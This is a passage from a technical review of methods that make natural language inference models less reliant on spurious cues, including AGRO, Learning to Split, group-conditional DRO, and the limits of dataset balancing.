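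On two other datasets, a gain on one cue did carry over to others. In CelebA, where the main exceptions are blond men, training group DRO on gender groups also raised accuracy on blond people with eyeglasses, from 53.8% to 82.7%. Paranjape and colleagues explain that the groups share examples, since one photograph can show several of the attributes. In MultiNLI, few examples are exceptions to both the negation and overlap cues. A hypothesis with *never* can consist entirely of words from its premise only if the premise also contains *never*, so giving the negation groups more weight rarely adds weight to pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic.

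### Searching for cues without naming them

AGRO, the last method in the table, improved both groups without any information about either cue. The name stands for Adversarial Group discovery for Distributionally Robust Optimization. It trains two networks with opposite goals:

1. A first model trains briefly with ERM. To see where it makes mistakes, Paranjape and colleagues train it repeatedly on part of the data and collect its predictions on the rest.
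2. A second network, the grouper, gives each training pair a probability of belonging to each of nine groups. Its inputs are the pair's label, the first model's predictions, and numerical representations of the pair from before and after fine-tuning. The grouper learns to form groups that make the loss of the worst ones as high as possible.
3. The task model then trains with group DRO on those groups.

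AGRO's accuracy on the negation group came within two points of group DRO's, and on the overlap group it beat ERM by 6.3 points. But on HANS it scored 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for ERM, so the gain on MultiNLI's own overlap exceptions did not carry over to HANS's artificial ones. Both scores are well above those of the 2019 models. If the ERM model still labels nearly every HANS entailment correctly, it must be right on about 49% of the non-entailments.

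Paranjape and colleagues report an average improvement of 3% over ERM across seven test sets from other sources. This is a relative improvement, equal to about 1.2 percentage points. More than half of it comes from one difficult set, Adversarial NLI, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to 34.9%.

Some of the groups that AGRO formed point to cues that the benchmark did not include. In one group, the hypotheses contain words such as *all*, *only* and *solely*, and the model tends to predict "neutral". The model predicts "contradiction" in another group, where the two sentences contain words with opposite meanings, and in a third, where they contain different numbers. One premise in the third group describes an abbey founded in the 12th century and named after St Columba, "who had brought Christianity to western Scotland 600 years earlier". The hypothesis says that Christianity reached Scotland in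 the 6th century. The dates agree, but the model predicted contradiction.

People wrote those descriptions by reading the groups, so the descriptions could be wrong. As a check, Paranjape and colleagues showed graduate students examples from a group and asked which of two further examples belonged with them. The students were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, across groups from MultiNLI, film reviews and CelebA. So people can often, but not always, recognize what the examples in a group have in common.

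Bao and Barzilay's method, Learning to Split, looks for a single division of the data instead of nine groups. It searches for a training part and a testing part such that a model trained on the first fails on the second. One network, the Splitter, assigns each pair to a part based on the pair and its label. Another, the Predictor, is trained from scratch each round on the training part and then labels the testing part. The Splitter then learns to leave the pairs that the Predictor got wrong in the testing part and to move the others out, and the cycle repeats until the gap in the Predictor's performance between the two parts stops growing. To rule out trivial solutions, one penalty keeps about 75% of the pairs in the training part and another keeps the mix of labels similar in both parts.

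When the negation split's training data was divided at random into a training part and a testing part, a BERT model trained on the first scored 79.4% on the second. When a model called the Splitter learned how to divide the data, BERT scored 27.8%, which is worse than guessing. The Splitter had found the negation cue by itself. In its training part, most pairs with a negation word were contradictions, while in its testing part most were entailment or neutral pairs.

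Negation can explain only a little of the drop. The two minority groups make up 1.7% of the data, so even if the Splitter put all of them in the testing part, they would fill about 7% of it, and BERT was wrong on 72% of it. Wrong labels may explain more. Bao and Barzilay tested their method on images of handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels. When 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, the Splitter put more than 99% of the mislabeled images in the testing part. If 7% of MultiNLI's training labels are wrong, as the votes on the development set suggest, those pairs could fill another 28% of the testing part. Other cues and hard pairs would still have to account for about half of BERT's errors.

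Bao and Barzilay then used the learned division, instead of the negation attribute, to form six groups for group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on the negation groups rose from 60.4% with ERM to 72.1%, without negation annotations in training or tuning. JTT reached 64.4% under the same conditions. Bao and Barzilay did not test the model on overlap or any other cue, so the gain could be specific to negation. A single two-way division also has to combine every cue that the Splitter finds, and they leave finding several different divisions to future work.

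### When the groups don't match the cues

Group DRO can change the weight of a group only as a whole. If a group mixes pairs that follow a shortcut with pairs that break it, more weight on the group strengthens the shortcut and weakens it at the same time. Zhou and colleagues built such groups from MultiNLI on purpose:

| Group | Contents in the training data |
|---|---|
| Plain | all 191,341 pairs without a listed word |
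| Mixed A | 1,406 contradictions with *nobody* or *nothing*; 3,065 other pairs with *no* or *never* |
| Mixed B | 9,897 contradictions with *no* or *never*; 466 other pairs with *nobody* or *nothing* |

In Mixed A, pairs with *nobody* are always contradictions and pairs with *no* never are, while in Mixed B it is the reverse. To break the link between *no* or *never* and contradiction, so that only a third of the pairs with those words are contradictions, a researcher would have to give each pair in Mixed A about 6.5 times the weight of a pair in Mixed B. But those weights raise the share of contradictions among pairs with *nobody* or *nothing* from 75% to 95%. No choice of group weights can bring both shares down to a third.

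Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa with these three groups and measured its accuracy on the worst of nine test groups, which pair each of the three labels with one of three conditions: neither set of words, *nobody* or *nothing*, or *no* or *never*. Group DRO scored 77.9% when it trained on the same nine groups, but 69.7% with the three mixed groups, about the same as ERM's 70.8%.

Their remedy, group-conditional DRO, also weights the pairs inside each group. It chooses the worst case from the set

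$$\left\{\, q(g)\,q(x,y \mid g) \;:\; q(g) \le \frac{p(g)}{\alpha},\quad \frac{1}{N} \le q(x,y \mid g) \le \frac{p(x,y \mid g)}{\beta} \right\}$$

Here $p(g)$ is a group's share of the training data, $p(x,y \mid g)$ is a pair's share of its group, and $N$ is the number of training pairs. The constant $\alpha$ limits how much weight a group can gain, and $\beta$ does the same for a pair within its group. In each group, the pairs with the highest losses get $1/\beta$ times their normal weight and the rest get the minimum, $1/N$. For a group of $n$ pairs, the fraction that gets the high weight is

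$$\beta\,\frac{N-n}{N-n\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the value that Zhou and colleagues used for MultiNLI's mixed groups, 1.8% of the plain group, 19.7% of Mixed A and 19.2% of Mixed B count five times as much as usual. The other pairs in Mixed B count about a twentieth as much as usual. The 466 exceptions are 4.5% of Mixed B, so if they are hard for the model, they all get the high weight, while most of the easy contradictions get the low one.

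Group-conditional DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.3% with the mixed groups, 5.7 points above group DRO. The smallest of the nine test groups should have only about 130 pairs, so if it was the worst, the standard error is nearly four points. However, Zhou and colleagues also found large gains on CelebA and on a set of offensive tweets. Their MultiNLI groups are more adversarial than any a researcher would form by accident. The tweets are a more realistic case, because the groups were defined by English dialect alone. On the tweets, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 35.2%, about the same as ERM's, and group-conditional DRO's was 48.4%.

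However, the method still needs the right groups for tuning. Zhou and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on the matched groups of the validation set, which requires knowing the cues.

### Why one can't simply add attributes

The obvious extension of the negation split is to add a mark for every known cue. With three labels and $k$ yes-or-no cues, the number of groups is

$$3 \times 2^k$$

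One cue gives the familiar six groups, and five give 96. The average size would still look reasonable, at about 2,100 training pairs, but the smallest groups would run out of data almost at once. Entailment with a negation word has 1,521 training pairs. If each further cue occurred in 4% of the pairs, independently of the others, the combination of all of them would shrink as follows:

| Cues | Groups | Entailments in the training data that have every cue |
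|---|---|---|
| 1 (negation) | 6 | 1,521 |
| 2 | 12 | 61 |
| 3 | 24 | 2 |
| 5 | 96 | 0 |

Even with two cues, small groups cause problems in both training and testing. A training method that samples all 12 groups equally often, as group DRO does, would show the model each of the 61 pairs about 280 times per epoch, which encourages memorization. The test set would have about 36 such pairs, so the standard error at 70% accuracy would be 7.6 percentage points. Assuming the cues are independent also overstates the size of some groups, because a hypothesis with a negation word is less likely to overlap fully with the premise.

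Scoring each cue separately keeps the number of groups from multiplying. Five cues then need 30 overlapping groups instead of 96, and no group is smaller than the rarest exception to a single cue. Paranjape and colleagues score negation and overlap separately. But separate scores can't show a failure that occurs only when two cues appear together, such as a negation in the premise and high overlap.

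Group sizes matter less if a method doesn't use the cues to define groups. With the product-of-experts method in *UNMASK*, for example, a tenth cue adds one input to the small model instead of doubling the number of groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lists imperfect groups and multiple spurious features among the subjects of recent work. It also notes that one extension of group DRO from 2021 still assumes that the mix of examples inside each group stays fixed. That assumption fails in Zhou and colleagues' mixed groups.

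### The limits of balancing

Instead of reweighting groups, researchers could try to build a dataset in which no cue predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that fully achieving this is neither possible nor desirable.

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which the builders of a benchmark remove the examples that a current model solves easily, and within a year or two larger models solve what is left. Accuracy on HellaSWAG, a commonsense benchmark built this way, rose from 47% at release to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky attribute such gains to models learning ever subtler correlations, although larger models may also understand more.

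Their main argument uses a toy set of four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once under each label, so no single word predicts the label, and the set meets the condition of Gardner and colleagues. But a model can memorize the two-word phrases instead of learning what *not* does. It will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good" alone. To prevent this, the dataset's builders would have to balance pairs of words too, and then longer phrases.

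Balancing every combination, however, leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with a function of two binary inputs that returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither input predicts the output alone, but together they determine it. Balancing the combinations requires adding each of the four cases again with the opposite output, and then even the two inputs together no longer predict the output.

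Negation in inference has the same structure. Under Doan and colleagues' formula, two sentences about the same event contradict each other only if exactly one of them is negated. A researcher can balance negation in each sentence separately without breaking this rule. But balancing the combination within such pairs would require adding pairs that have exactly one negated sentence and are wrongly labeled as entailment.

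The choice is less stark in practice than this argument makes it seem. Nobody proposes to balance whole sentences, and Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing at some intermediate level removes the harmful cues and keeps the useful ones. They claim only that balancing can't remove every spurious correlation, and they agree in a footnote that it reduces some of them and can improve generalization.

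Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection to full balancing is that some correlations are worth learning. People rarely say everything they mean, so readers have to fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that a person who receives a gift is happy. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but they argue that a model without them would understand less. They distinguish such defaults from artifacts, such as the word *cat* predicting contradiction in SNLI, and argue that full balancing would remove both.

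This applies only partly to MultiNLI. The premise supplies context, so a model should rarely need to rely on what the hypothesis alone suggests. But many of the labels depend on default assumptions. In the pair about the White House tour, a model that had unlearned every default would have no basis for predicting entailment.

Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather change how models are trained than keep filtering the data. They suggest teaching models specific constructions (negation is the first they list), letting models abstain or ask when they lack enough context, and relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets.
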